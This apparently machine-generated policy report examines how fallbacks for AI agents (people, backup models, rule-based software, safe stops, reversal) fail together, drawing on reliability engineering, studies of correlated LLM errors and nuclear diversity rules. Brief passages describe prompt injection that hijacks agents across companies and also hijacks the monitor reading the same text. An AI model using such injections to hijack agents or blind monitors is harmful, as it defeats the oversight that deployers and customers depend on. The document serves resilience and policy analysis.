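# Policy options for keeping the fallbacks of AI agents working when many agents fail together

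## What a fallback for an AI agent is and why many can fail at once

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as making payments, booking travel or driving a car, with little step-by-step supervision. Organisations that hand work to agents usually keep a fallback for when an agent fails or someone has to switch it off. The fallback can be a person, another AI model, a simpler program or a procedure that stops the work safely. Most fallbacks are suited to one agent failing while the rest keep working. But one event can also disable hundreds or thousands of agents together, and then the fallback may be far too small for the work, or may stop for the same reason the agents did. Versions of this problem arose in power grids, nuclear plants, airlines, clearing houses and banks long before AI agents existed, so the rules on redundancy in those industries are an obvious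 place for regulators to look.

### Agents, deployers and five kinds of fallback

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency if it pursues harder goals, works in more complicated surroundings, copes better with surprises and needs less human intervention. This independence makes fallbacks difficult. When nobody watches each step, an agent may have done a lot before anyone learns that it has failed, and there may be nobody available who knows how far it got.

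The white paper divides responsibility among the developer who trains the model, the deployer who builds and operates a system on top of it, and the user who gives that system a particular goal. One company can hold several of these roles. For fallbacks, the relevant deployer is the organisation that uses the agent to provide a service and is responsible for that service, such as a bank that offers its customers a loan chatbot bought from a software firm.

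The oldest fallback is human takeover, in which a clerk picks up the conversation or a remote operator guides the car. People can handle requests that no one planned for, but a deployer has only as many staff available as it has trained and put on shift.

A deployer can instead send the work to a second AI model, which can start within seconds and take on far more work than a human team. Shavit and colleagues leave open when a second agent can serve as the fallback for the first and where this approach might fail. The answer depends largely on what the two agents have in common.

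Rule-based software follows fixed instructions, like a telephone menu or a credit check with a set threshold. It handles new kinds of requests badly, so it can usually cover only the routine part of an agent's job. But it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model, because it works quite differently.

In a safe stop, the agent stops acting and leaves things in a safe state, the condition in which it does the least harm once it can no longer do its task. The stop can be partial. For example, a deployer might revoke an agent's access to financial credentials but let the rest of its work continue. Stopping can also cause harm. Shavit and colleagues mention a malfunctioning agent that is still helping in a life-threatening emergency. A halt that is safe for one vehicle can also block a road when many vehicles stop together, as in the robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan.

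The fifth kind is reversing actions the agent has already taken, such as refunding a payment, cancelling a booking or restoring a deleted file. This depends on a reliable record of what the agent did. Some actions cannot be cleanly reversed and need a repair instead. In one example from the white paper, someone shuts down an agent arranging a five-person meeting after it has sent two invitations. The proposed remedy is a script, prepared in advance, that tells the two invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen. As tasks grow longer, such clean-up may itself require an agent, which would leave the deployer relying again on the technology that failed.

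### Enough staff for an ordinary day

Shavit and colleagues illustrate joint failure with a lender whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time. The company keeps a small staff to handle those cases. Then a rare fault takes down every chatbot at once, the staff cannot cope, and loan approval stops.

An illustrative calculation shows why a sensible manager could choose too small a team. Suppose the lender has 1,000 chatbot conversations open at any moment, and each has a 1% chance of needing a person, independently of the others. On average, ten customers need help at the same time, and a team of 20 is large enough except at one or two moments in a thousand. Now suppose that once in ten years, a single event disables every chatbot for a day. This raises the long-run failure rate from 1% to about 1.03%, a change nobody would notice in a monthly report. But on that day, all 1,000 customers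 need help from the team of 20 at the same time.

Routine records are therefore a poor guide to the risk of a joint failure, because nine quiet years look the same whether or not one comes in the tenth. Shavit and colleagues argue that employees who worry about such an event will struggle to justify the cost of enough staff, because the failure seems hypothetical. In the calculation above, they would be asking for 980 extra people who would have nothing to do on almost every working day. The lender would also be paying for a benefit that goes partly to others, since an applicant who loses a house purchase bears some of the harm from the halt.

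The white paper also warns of a longer-term problem: human expertise may decline in fields where agents do all the work, so that even a generous staff budget would not be enough to hire people who can take over. It asks policymakers and the industry to make fallbacks robust to correlated failures but does not specify how. Its example of a lender is hypothetical, and shows that a fallback can be adequate on every ordinary day and useless when many agents fail at once, but not how often such failures happen.

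### What disables many agents together

Failures are correlated when they happen together more often than they would if they were independent. The usual reason is a common cause, which is a single event or shared component that makes several systems fail. There are at least six common causes of failure for AI agents.

- Shared model. Many deployers rely on the same model or on closely similar ones, a condition known as monoculture. One bias in common training data could lead every recommendation agent to suppress the same news article, to take an example from Shavit and colleagues.
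- Shared cloud or network. On 12 November 2026 a software bug on Microsoft's networking gateway servers took down Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot for users in 74 countries and territories, as Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, recounts.
- Shared update. In 2024 a faulty update to cybersecurity software disabled about 8.5 million devices. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, notes that the incident had no direct connection with AI, but a bad update to a popular model could spread in much the same way.
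- Shared malicious input. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or an email that agents will read, a technique called prompt injection. Hostile prompts that corrupt one model can also work on others with similar training, so a single planted text may hijack agents at unrelated companies.
- Shared legal withdrawal. A government can order a model off the market, as the United States did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. An order of this kind reaches every deployer of the model, however well the model works.
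- Shared outside shock. Something in the world puts all the agents in a situation they handle badly, like the power cut that left robotaxis stopped in the streets of San Francisco.

Failures can also spread from agent to agent. Shavit and colleagues point out that agents shape the information other agents see and may communicate directly, so an error in one agent can reach others that have no faulty components.

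Which fallbacks still work depends largely on what caused the failure. If a model is defective, people and rule-based software can carry on, and perhaps a model from a different developer can too. A cloud outage may disable the agent, the second model and the rule-based program together if they all run in the same data centre. A network failure can stop even human takeover, which seems the most independent option, by depriving people of the telephones, screens and customer files they need. A deployer that calls a fallback independent therefore needs to specify which failures it is independent of.

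### Agents that keep running and act wrongly

An unavailable agent is easy to detect because requests to it time out or return errors. Software can then begin failover, the switch from the failed system to its fallback, without judging the quality of the agent's work.

An agent that keeps running but acts wrongly may never trigger a fallback. Suppose a shared fault leads the lender's chatbots to approve applicants they should refuse. No conversation breaks off and few customers complain, so the reserve staff receive no calls, and the lender finds out months later, when borrowers default. Human takeover or a safe stop would then prevent only further losses. The only fallback for loans already made is reversal, which is hard once the borrower has spent the money.

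Deployers can use a second AI system to monitor an agent. Shavit and colleagues caution that an input that makes the agent malfunction may do the same to the monitor. For example, a prompt injection could hijack both if they read the same text, and nobody would receive a warning. Checking every output with the same model can also double the computing bill, while a smaller, cheaper model may miss the larger one's mistakes.

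In financial markets, agents may cause harm without any of them making a mistake. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank warned that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify volatility and put pressure on liquidity, the ready availability of cash and buyers. If each agent is doing what its owner wants, a fallback that starts only when an individual agent fails would not start.

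The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen offered a vocabulary for these differences in *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a study they released on 23 November 2026. They use the word concentration for dependence on common providers, models or infrastructure, where one disruption affects many organisations at once. Correlation is their word for separate systems that share data, architecture or decision logic and so fail in similar ways, even with no common provider and no outage. (In this usage correlation is narrower than in the phrase "correlated failure", which covers both.)

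Concentration often shows up as an outage and correlation as a run of similar errors, but not always. One supplier can deliver a defective model to all its customers, and every copy will keep running. The more practical difference is how a deployer can detect each one. It can trace concentration through contracts and technical records if its suppliers disclose their own suppliers, but finding correlation requires comparing how the systems behave. Buying from two vendors therefore protects a deployer less than it appears to. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) explains that the two products may run on the same underlying model or cloud, and that even if they do not, they may make the same bad decisions.

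The study also sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The first zone holds limited, understandable losses that ordinary insurance can in principle cover. The second holds risks with identifiable causes that can hit many companies at once, and the failure of a known shared supplier fits this description fairly well. The third holds errors that are hard to understand and have unclear liability, and the fourth holds systemic risks whose scale and causes hardly anyone can determine in advance. Cueto reports that Zurich advises organisations to map their dependencies beyond direct suppliers and to test whether they can override AI decisions, switch to alternatives or keep critical activities running during a disruption.

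All of this rests on 50 interviews from July to September 2026, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside specialists. The researchers did not measure how often systemic AI failures occur or what they cost. People who insure companies are well placed to notice when seemingly separate risks might be connected, but their judgement is no substitute for loss data. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), which announced the study, says that failures "could spread across multiple businesses and entire industries". The interviews support this only as a possibility.

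### How far agents are in use

Some of the more detailed recent figures on AI agents come from UK finance. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, collected answers from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full survey that included detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, but far fewer let the agents act alone.

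| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. The lender whose chatbots decide on loans by themselves is still unusual in this sector, and in most of these firms a person already takes part in the work.

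Dependence on outside suppliers has gone further. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, and 53% of those classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships reported. These figures cover AI systems in general, not just agents, and they do not show whether a firm's fallback runs on the same cloud as the system it backs up. They do suggest that the conditions for concentration are in place before agents have broad autonomy, which leaves regulators some time. Firms are less prepared for agents that keep running but act wrongly, since only around half of the full-survey respondents reported ongoing monitoring.

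Consumers meet these agents less often than employees do. In the survey, 16% of firms used them for automated communication with customers, and 34% did so or planned to. The survey covers only firms, so it leaves out agents that people run for themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenClaw agents became popular during the year and raised several security concerns, in a market that generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices. When an agent used at home fails, its user is quite likely to be the only fallback.

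### What is not known

Nobody has good figures for how often agents fail together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records concerns that agents might collude or suffer correlated failures when they interact, but says that empirical evidence remains limited. That assessment dates from February 2026 and covers only interactions between agents, which are just part of the problem. The report also says that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are few and unstandardised, so even a single agent's failure rate, such as the lender's 1%, is often uncertain.

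The outages of November 2026 do not fill the gap. Kerravala, in a guest column for a technology news site, lists six between 12 and 17 November, at Microsoft, the business software company Workday, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and Apple. None was a cyberattack, and they appeared to be unrelated. No one has shown that AI caused any of them. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. It did describe an indirect connection, in which organisations are hurrying to patch software flaws that AI has found and the patching itself can cause faults.

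The six outages are therefore weak evidence about AI agents, but they are more informative about fallbacks. Microsoft had safeguards to contain problems within a region. When these failed, the bug spread worldwide. Workday had a disaster-recovery environment, a system for restoring service after a failure. An unintended connection between it and the live databases led to an outage that affected more than 10,000 companies.

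## Measuring how often an agent and its fallback fail together

A deployer can usually find out how often its agent fails and how often its fallback fails, but these two rates do not determine how often both fail at once, which is the rate its customers depend on. If each fails on 1% of occasions, the joint failure rate could be anything from zero, if they never fail together, to 1%, if they always do. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, which is near the bottom of that range. This is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that the fallback is equally likely to fail whether or not the agent is down.

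The correct calculation multiplies the agent's failure rate by the fallback's failure rate on the occasions when the agent has failed.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple model for this problem, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. The model divides a unit's failures into those that affect it alone and those from a common cause that disables every similar unit too. The share that comes from common causes is β, the beta factor. If two similar units each fail with probability Q, the chance that both fail is about

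βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the chance that a common cause disables both, and the second is the chance that both fail at the same time from separate causes. The results below are for Q = 1%.

| Case | Chance that all units fail | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Two units, fully independent (β = 0) | 0.010% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two units, β = 10% | 0.108% | 1 in 925 |
| The same, with all independent failures removed | 0.100% | 1 in 1,000 |
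| Two units, β = 5% | 0.059% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Three units, β = 10% | 0.100% | 1 in 1,000 |

With β at 10%, joint failure is almost 11 times as likely as multiplying the two failure probabilities would suggest, and common causes account for nearly all of it. Eliminating every independent failure would cut the probability of joint failure by only 7.5%, while halving β would cut it by 45%. Adding a third similar unit would also cut it by only about 7.5%, because the model assumes that a common cause disables every unit, however many there are. That assumption is too pessimistic for causes that affect only some of the units.

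A fallback sized for ordinary days can be too small even when β is low. The lender with 1,000 chatbots loses all of them on the one bad day in ten years, but that day accounts for less than 3% of all chatbot failures, so β is below 3%.

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is what the units have in common that exposes them both to the root cause. If a faulty update disables an agent and its fallback, the update is the root cause and the model they share is the coupling factor. Better testing of updates prevents some failures of every kind. Running the fallback on something the update does not affect lowers β, even if updates become no more reliable.

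The model has to be used carefully when the fallback is a team of people, because β doesn't count cascades, in which one failure causes the next. The slides treat these as a different kind of dependent failure. If 1,000 chatbots stop and their customers overwhelm 20 clerks, the chatbots' failure has caused the clerks' failure. The two have no common cause, so β could be zero and the fallback would still collapse. Even when β is low, a rule on how large the fallback must be is still needed.

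The formula also assumes similar units, but fallbacks tend to differ from the agents they replace. Engineers sometimes use the geometric mean of the two failure rates in place of Q, but Rausand and Lundteigen warn that this can give unrealistic results when the rates differ greatly. If an agent fails 10% of the time and its fallback, a simple program, fails 0.001% of the time, the geometric mean is 0.1%. With β at 10%, the formula then puts joint failure at about 0.01%. That is impossible, because the two can't fail together more often than the program fails, which is 0.001% of the time.

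An idle fallback can have a fault that nobody notices until they try to use the fallback. If hidden common-cause faults arise once in ten years on average and the deployer tests once a year, each fault lasts about six months before anyone finds it, so the deployer has no working fallback about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce that to about 0.4%.

### Programs written separately

The best-known test of whether failures are independent used ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The vote helps if the programs rarely make the same mistake. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether to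 launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another, heavily tested program. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs, as many as eight failed together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently.

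Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. Their programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts were hardest. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements. One reasonable objection is that the programmers were students. Later experiments had much lower error rates, according to Shape of Code, though replications also found common faults. Another is that all 27 programmers worked from the same specification, which may have led them into the same errors. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures.

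In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 programs from the 1986 specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust, and could not retry the 21 that failed the acceptance test. According to Shape of Code, if the programs had failed independently, a million inputs would have produced 6 joint failures for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424, so changing the programming language made no visible difference.

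The AI-written programs in Pascal and Rust failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with about 10 times for the students' programs. This ratio is so high partly because programs that seldom fail have a very low expected rate of joint failure. The AI-written programs actually failed together on fewer inputs, about 0.04% compared with 0.13% for the students' programs, although there were also fewer AI programs in each language to fail. Users of the system care about this joint rate, so the higher ratio doesn't make the AI-written programs the worse choice.

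### What studies of language models measure

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, evaluated more than 350 models. On Helm, a public leaderboard with the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

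Kim and colleagues' 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas a beta factor concerns how often both are wrong. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions and each gets 100 wrong. If they fail independently, both will be wrong on about 10, and at 60% agreement they will give the same wrong answer on about 6. If both are instead wrong on 90, they will give the same wrong answer on 54. The agreement rate is 60% in both cases, but the first pair has no tendency to fail together, while the second pair almost always does.

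The 60% figure is more useful for judging whether a second model would work as a monitor, since comparing the two models' answers can't reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model to grade others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct.

The researchers also found that models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same company or shared an architecture. Errors were also more alike between accurate models with neither in common, so better models may provide less variety than their different names suggest. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a deployer that picked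 both from a list of suppliers would have had no way of knowing their errors were so alike.

Adding more models does not necessarily keep them from failing together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper's explanation for this gap is shared errors, but a vote that counts weak and strong models equally can be less accurate than the best model even without shared errors. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but it was difficult to know which one.

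With three or more systems, knowing how often each pair fails together is not enough to work out how often they all do. For example, a deployer might have an agent, a backup model and a model that monitors both, facing four equally common kinds of task. In one case, all three models fail on the first kind, and each fails alone on one of the others. In a second case, each pair fails together on a different kind, and no model fails on the fourth. In both cases, each model fails on half the tasks and each pair fails together on a quarter, as it would if the two models' failures were independent. But all three fail together on a quarter of tasks in the first case and never in the second.

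Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.3%. (Chen uses β for the share of questions that every model gets wrong, which is not the beta factor.) The 5.2% is only 17 of the 330 problems, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The test format also mattered. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, all the models failed on 12.7%. Multiple choice probably hides some joint failures, because among dozens of models at least one is likely to guess correctly.

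### Agents that share a model

These studies scored answers to questions, whereas *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested agents on retail and financial work, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary program code, not an AI judge, checked whether each agent had broken a hard rule. In each of the main experiment's 18,000 tasks, one agent handed its work to a second. The first always ran on Mistral Small, a mid-sized open model. The second ran on the same model, a smaller one from the same vendor, or one of Google's Gemma models. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting the data.

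| Model behind the second agent | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both, if independent | Both, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Different model, different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

With the same model in both positions, at least one agent failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 of them, or 90%. Changing the second model significantly weakened the association between the two agents' failures, once the researchers adjusted for how often each agent failed. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent further difference, contrary to their prediction. Using a different vendor's model as the fallback, instead of an identical model, reduced joint failure only from 36.3% to 33.1% (last column).

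A handoff is an imperfect stand-in for a fallback because the second agent works from whatever the first one produced, and a bad start can spoil its work. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran smaller experiments in which agents worked separately on the same task. The agents again failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In one experiment, two copies of the same model worked without seeing each other's output. Of the tasks that at least one copy failed, both failed about 83% to 85%.

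The size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. The models tested were mid-sized and failed more than a third of the time, and Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test whether the strongest models behave the same way in matched comparisons. They tried only one alternative from the same vendor and one from another, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule about vendors. The smaller Mistral model was also weaker, so it is hard to separate the effect of switching models from the effect of using a worse one. Every agent also had the same short limit on output length, which could have caused some of the shared failures.

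The paper also cites a joint error rate 3.53 times what would be expected if errors were independent, a figure from a separate 2026 study by McDonnell and colleagues. The three "agents" in that study were classical machine-learning programs that classified network intrusions and hospital readmissions. The result is evidence that correlated errors also occur outside language models, but the study did not test agents that share a language model.

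### Figures a regulator could ask for

A regulator could require four counts from the same set of tasks: how often the agent and its fallback both worked, only the agent failed, only the fallback failed, and both failed. Anyone can then calculate the joint failure rate and, more usefully, how often the fallback failed when the agent did. Separate reliability figures for the agent and the fallback are not enough to calculate either.

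Raw counts are safer than a single summary statistic. In another of Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, the first agent ran on Grok 4.5, a much stronger model. Over 1,901 tasks, the first agent failed 33 times and the second 113 times. The second agent failed on all 33 tasks that the first did, which the first agent's mistakes may explain, since this was a handoff. Because the second agent also failed on 80 other tasks, both failed on only 29% of the tasks that either failed, which looks reassuring next to the earlier 90%. A deployer that reported only the 29% would have concealed that the second agent failed every time the first did.

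The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of statistic. A good agent hardly ever fails on routine inputs, so a test that uses only those may not show how the fallback performs when the agent fails. Regulators could ask for results on rare and stressful inputs, such as hostile prompts, unusual requests, sudden surges and the loss of a cloud region. These results are not everyday failure rates. To estimate how often joint failures will happen, they must be multiplied by how often the stress occurs. If a cloud region fails once every two years, and tests show that the agent and fallback both fail in one such event out of five, the deployer should expect a joint failure from this cause about once in ten years. Engineers call this explicit modelling, and use β for the causes they cannot list.

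The first half of the calculation needs data from outside the firm, and that data is poor. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that AI incident reports rarely include how much the systems were used, which is needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate. They propose registries that publish how many systems are in service, or how many hours or tool calls they have run. A rule that requires incident reports without these usage figures would provide examples of joint failure but no way to estimate how often it happens.

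### Why rare joint failures resist estimation

Even a careful deployer will struggle to show that joint failures are rare. If a system passes n independent trials without a joint failure, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a joint failure. Showing that an event that depends on the calendar happens less than once in ten years takes about 30 years without one.

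The trials must also be independent, and requests to an AI agent often are not. A deployer that handles 30,000 requests in an afternoon has still observed its cloud provider for only one afternoon. Pooling data across 500 deployers has the same weakness, because an outage that hits all 500 provides only one independent observation.

Butler and Finelli of NASA extended this argument to life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the extreme reliability such software needs. They also concluded that experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently in that range, so independence would have to be assumed. A lender's chatbots need far less reliability, and a large test could measure a joint failure rate of 1 in 925, but it is much harder to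 measure how often a rare event disables every chatbot.

Fitting a standard formula to the available data can produce a misleading estimate that more data doesn't correct. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three agents whose individual and pairwise success rates matched a common statistical model exactly. The model implied a 39% chance that all three would succeed, but the true chance was 33%. A 95% lower bound should fall at or below the true value in 95 runs out of 100. It did so in 36% of runs with 250 tasks each, and in only 1% of runs with 2,000 tasks, because the additional data made the estimate more precise around the wrong number.

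An alternative is to report the worst case consistent with the measurements. In a test with four copies of one model, all four succeeded on 53% of 717 tasks. The lower bound on that figure was only 25% when calculated from data on single agents and pairs, and rose to 41% when data on groups of three were added. Regulators may find such cautious figures more useful than a confident estimate, although the calculation becomes impractical for large groups of agents.

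The nuclear industry has dealt with scarce data on common-cause failures partly by sharing it through an international exchange that began in 1994. AI deployers could do something similar, but their data would go out of date quickly because a developer may replace a model within a year. Pan and colleagues argue that a change of model, prompt or tool can invalidate earlier evidence, so the affected parts need testing again.

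### Setting β by checklist

When engineers lack failure data, they estimate β from the design. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987, with eight headings that include separation, similarity, procedures and training. An assessor grades each from worst to best, adds up the points for those grades and divides by 50,000. The resulting β ranges from about 0.1% if every grade is the best to about 30% if every grade is the worst. Moving similarity from the worst grade to the middle one lowers β by 3.3 percentage points, while the same improvement in procedures lowers it by almost 6. AI deployers who think only about which model to buy can miss the risk from shared procedures, since one operations team can break two very different systems with the same mistaken setting.

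The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, has its own list of 37 yes-or-no questions. The answers give a β between 0.5% and 5% for the part of a system that makes decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen record several complaints about the list. Many questions are ambiguous even to designers, the scores seem somewhat arbitrary, and fixing one or two weaknesses may not change the result, so there is less reason to fix them.

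A regulator could apply the method to AI agents but should not reuse its numbers, which reflect expert judgement about industrial equipment. Putting Bhardwaj and colleagues' main results into the beta-factor formula gives a β of about 95% for two agents on the same model and about 88% for agents on models from different vendors. Those values are probably too high for most fallbacks, since the formula treats every hard task and every spoiled handoff as a common cause. They are still so far above the standard's 10% ceiling that a deployer should not assume the ceiling applies.

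One workable rule would set a cautious default β for each type of cause and let deployers lower it by producing joint test results. A fallback on the same model as the agent would start at 100% for faults in the model itself, and so earn no credit for them. It could start much lower for the crash of a single server if it runs on different machines from the agent.

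## Requiring fallbacks that differ from the agents they replace

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started automatically. The first tsunami wave arrived 41 minutes later. INPO's *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident* (2011), an account from the US nuclear industry's safety body, puts the highest wave at 14 to 15 metres, while the plant's design allowed for only 5.7 metres. After the flood, only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators was still supplying power. Ten of the 13 were in basements and needed seawater pumps on the shore for cooling, so a single wave could disable all ten.

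The other three generators were air-cooled, so they did not need the pumps. Two of them survived but were useless because the switchgear that connected them to the reactors was under water. The third, at Unit 6, was above the flood and kept running. By five the next morning, workers had connected it to Unit 5 as well, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). Elsewhere on the site, the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* reports, the blackouts lasted more than nine days, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

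Unit 1 also had a different kind of fallback, a pair of isolation condensers that could cool the reactor without pumps. When the power failed, their fail-safe logic closed the valves and stopped the cooling. The operators had no working instruments and at first assumed the condensers were still running.

Thirteen generators were ample protection against one engine failing to start, but their number mattered much less in a flood than their position, cooling and wiring. US nuclear companies later stocked portable pumps and generators at their plants and set up two shared stores, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can send equipment to any plant in the country. A flood at one plant is unlikely to reach a distant store, but the plant still has to manage on its own until the equipment arrives.

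### How the US nuclear regulator reviews diversity

Engineers use the word "diversity" for making a fallback deliberately different from the system it backs up, so that one cause is unlikely to defeat both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has detailed guidance on diversity in digital safety systems, where every copy of a program contains the same hidden defects. Its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) describes a review with four main steps.

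1. The applicant ranks the system by its importance to safety. The system that shuts down the reactor needs a more rigorous assessment than a chiller for the control room. If a minor system has a connection to a major one, the applicant must assess it by the methods for the major one.
2. The applicant assumes that a hidden defect makes all copies of a component fail together, and works out what would happen in each accident the plant has to withstand. It also considers the defect making equipment act when it should not.
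3. For each such failure, the applicant shows that the plant can prevent it or limit the harm, or that it adds little risk. If a significant failure remains, the applicant must provide a different way to do the same job or to make the plant safe by other means.
4. The control room must have displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, and these must be unlikely to fail from the same cause. An applicant can propose another arrangement if it is as safe.

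The different means in step 3 can be a non-digital system, a second digital system or a manual action by the operators. The NRC accepts a manual action only if the operators have enough time, can reach the equipment and have shown that they can do the job reliably. The manual controls should connect downstream of the equipment that might fail, since a switch is useless if its signal has to pass through a computer that has failed.

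The guidance also covers agents that keep running but act wrongly. If a cooling system starts only partly but signals a full start, operators may take longer to fix the problem than if it had not started at all.

Reviewers can judge whether two systems differ enough by using the six attributes in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, which Preckshot wrote for the NRC in 1994. Within each attribute, he ranked the differences by how much they help.

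| Attribute | Most effective difference | Least effective difference |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | Different arrangement of components |
| Equipment | Different makers and fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
| Function | Different physical mechanisms, such as control rods and boron | Different response times |
| People | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
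| Signal | Different quantities, sensed by different physical effects | The same quantity, sensed by a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms and logic | Different programming languages |

The low rank of programming languages is consistent with the 2026 experiment on AI coding agents, in which changing the language made no visible difference to joint failures. Preckshot also warned that buying from two makers does not guarantee diversity, because both may sell the same third company's circuit board under their own labels. Yet according to the National Academies, the NRC's 1996 guidelines accepted two digital systems as diverse if they came from different vendors, which is known as "nameplate" diversity. This would be a poor test for AI agents, since two products with different brands may run on the same model.

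Preckshot insisted that diversity cannot replace independence. Two different programs will still stop together if they share a power supply and it fails. The current guidance applies the same reasoning to maintenance tools. If an applicant relies on differences within a digital system to rule out a shared failure, the different parts must not share a tool whose fault could affect them all.

The NRC has become more flexible about when it requires diversity. Its 1993 policy required a diverse means whenever a shared failure could disable a safety function, while its 2023 policy lets applicants rely on other measures if they show these are adequate. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed rule, keeps that flexibility. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a further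 proposal from July 2026 to let applicants justify departures from the general design criteria without requesting a separate exemption. One of those criteria calls for diversity in protection systems as far as practical.

A regulator of AI agents has less room for such flexibility. The NRC accepts testing as one alternative, but the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. This is feasible for a simple device but impossible for an agent that reads free text. An AI deployer would therefore find it hard to argue that an important function does not need a fallback that differs from the agent.

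### Dissimilar computers in airliners

American and European airworthiness rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe and that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable, which official guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. As Butler and Finelli argued, testing cannot demonstrate that level of software reliability, so manufacturers build differences into their flight computers, although the rules do not prescribe this.

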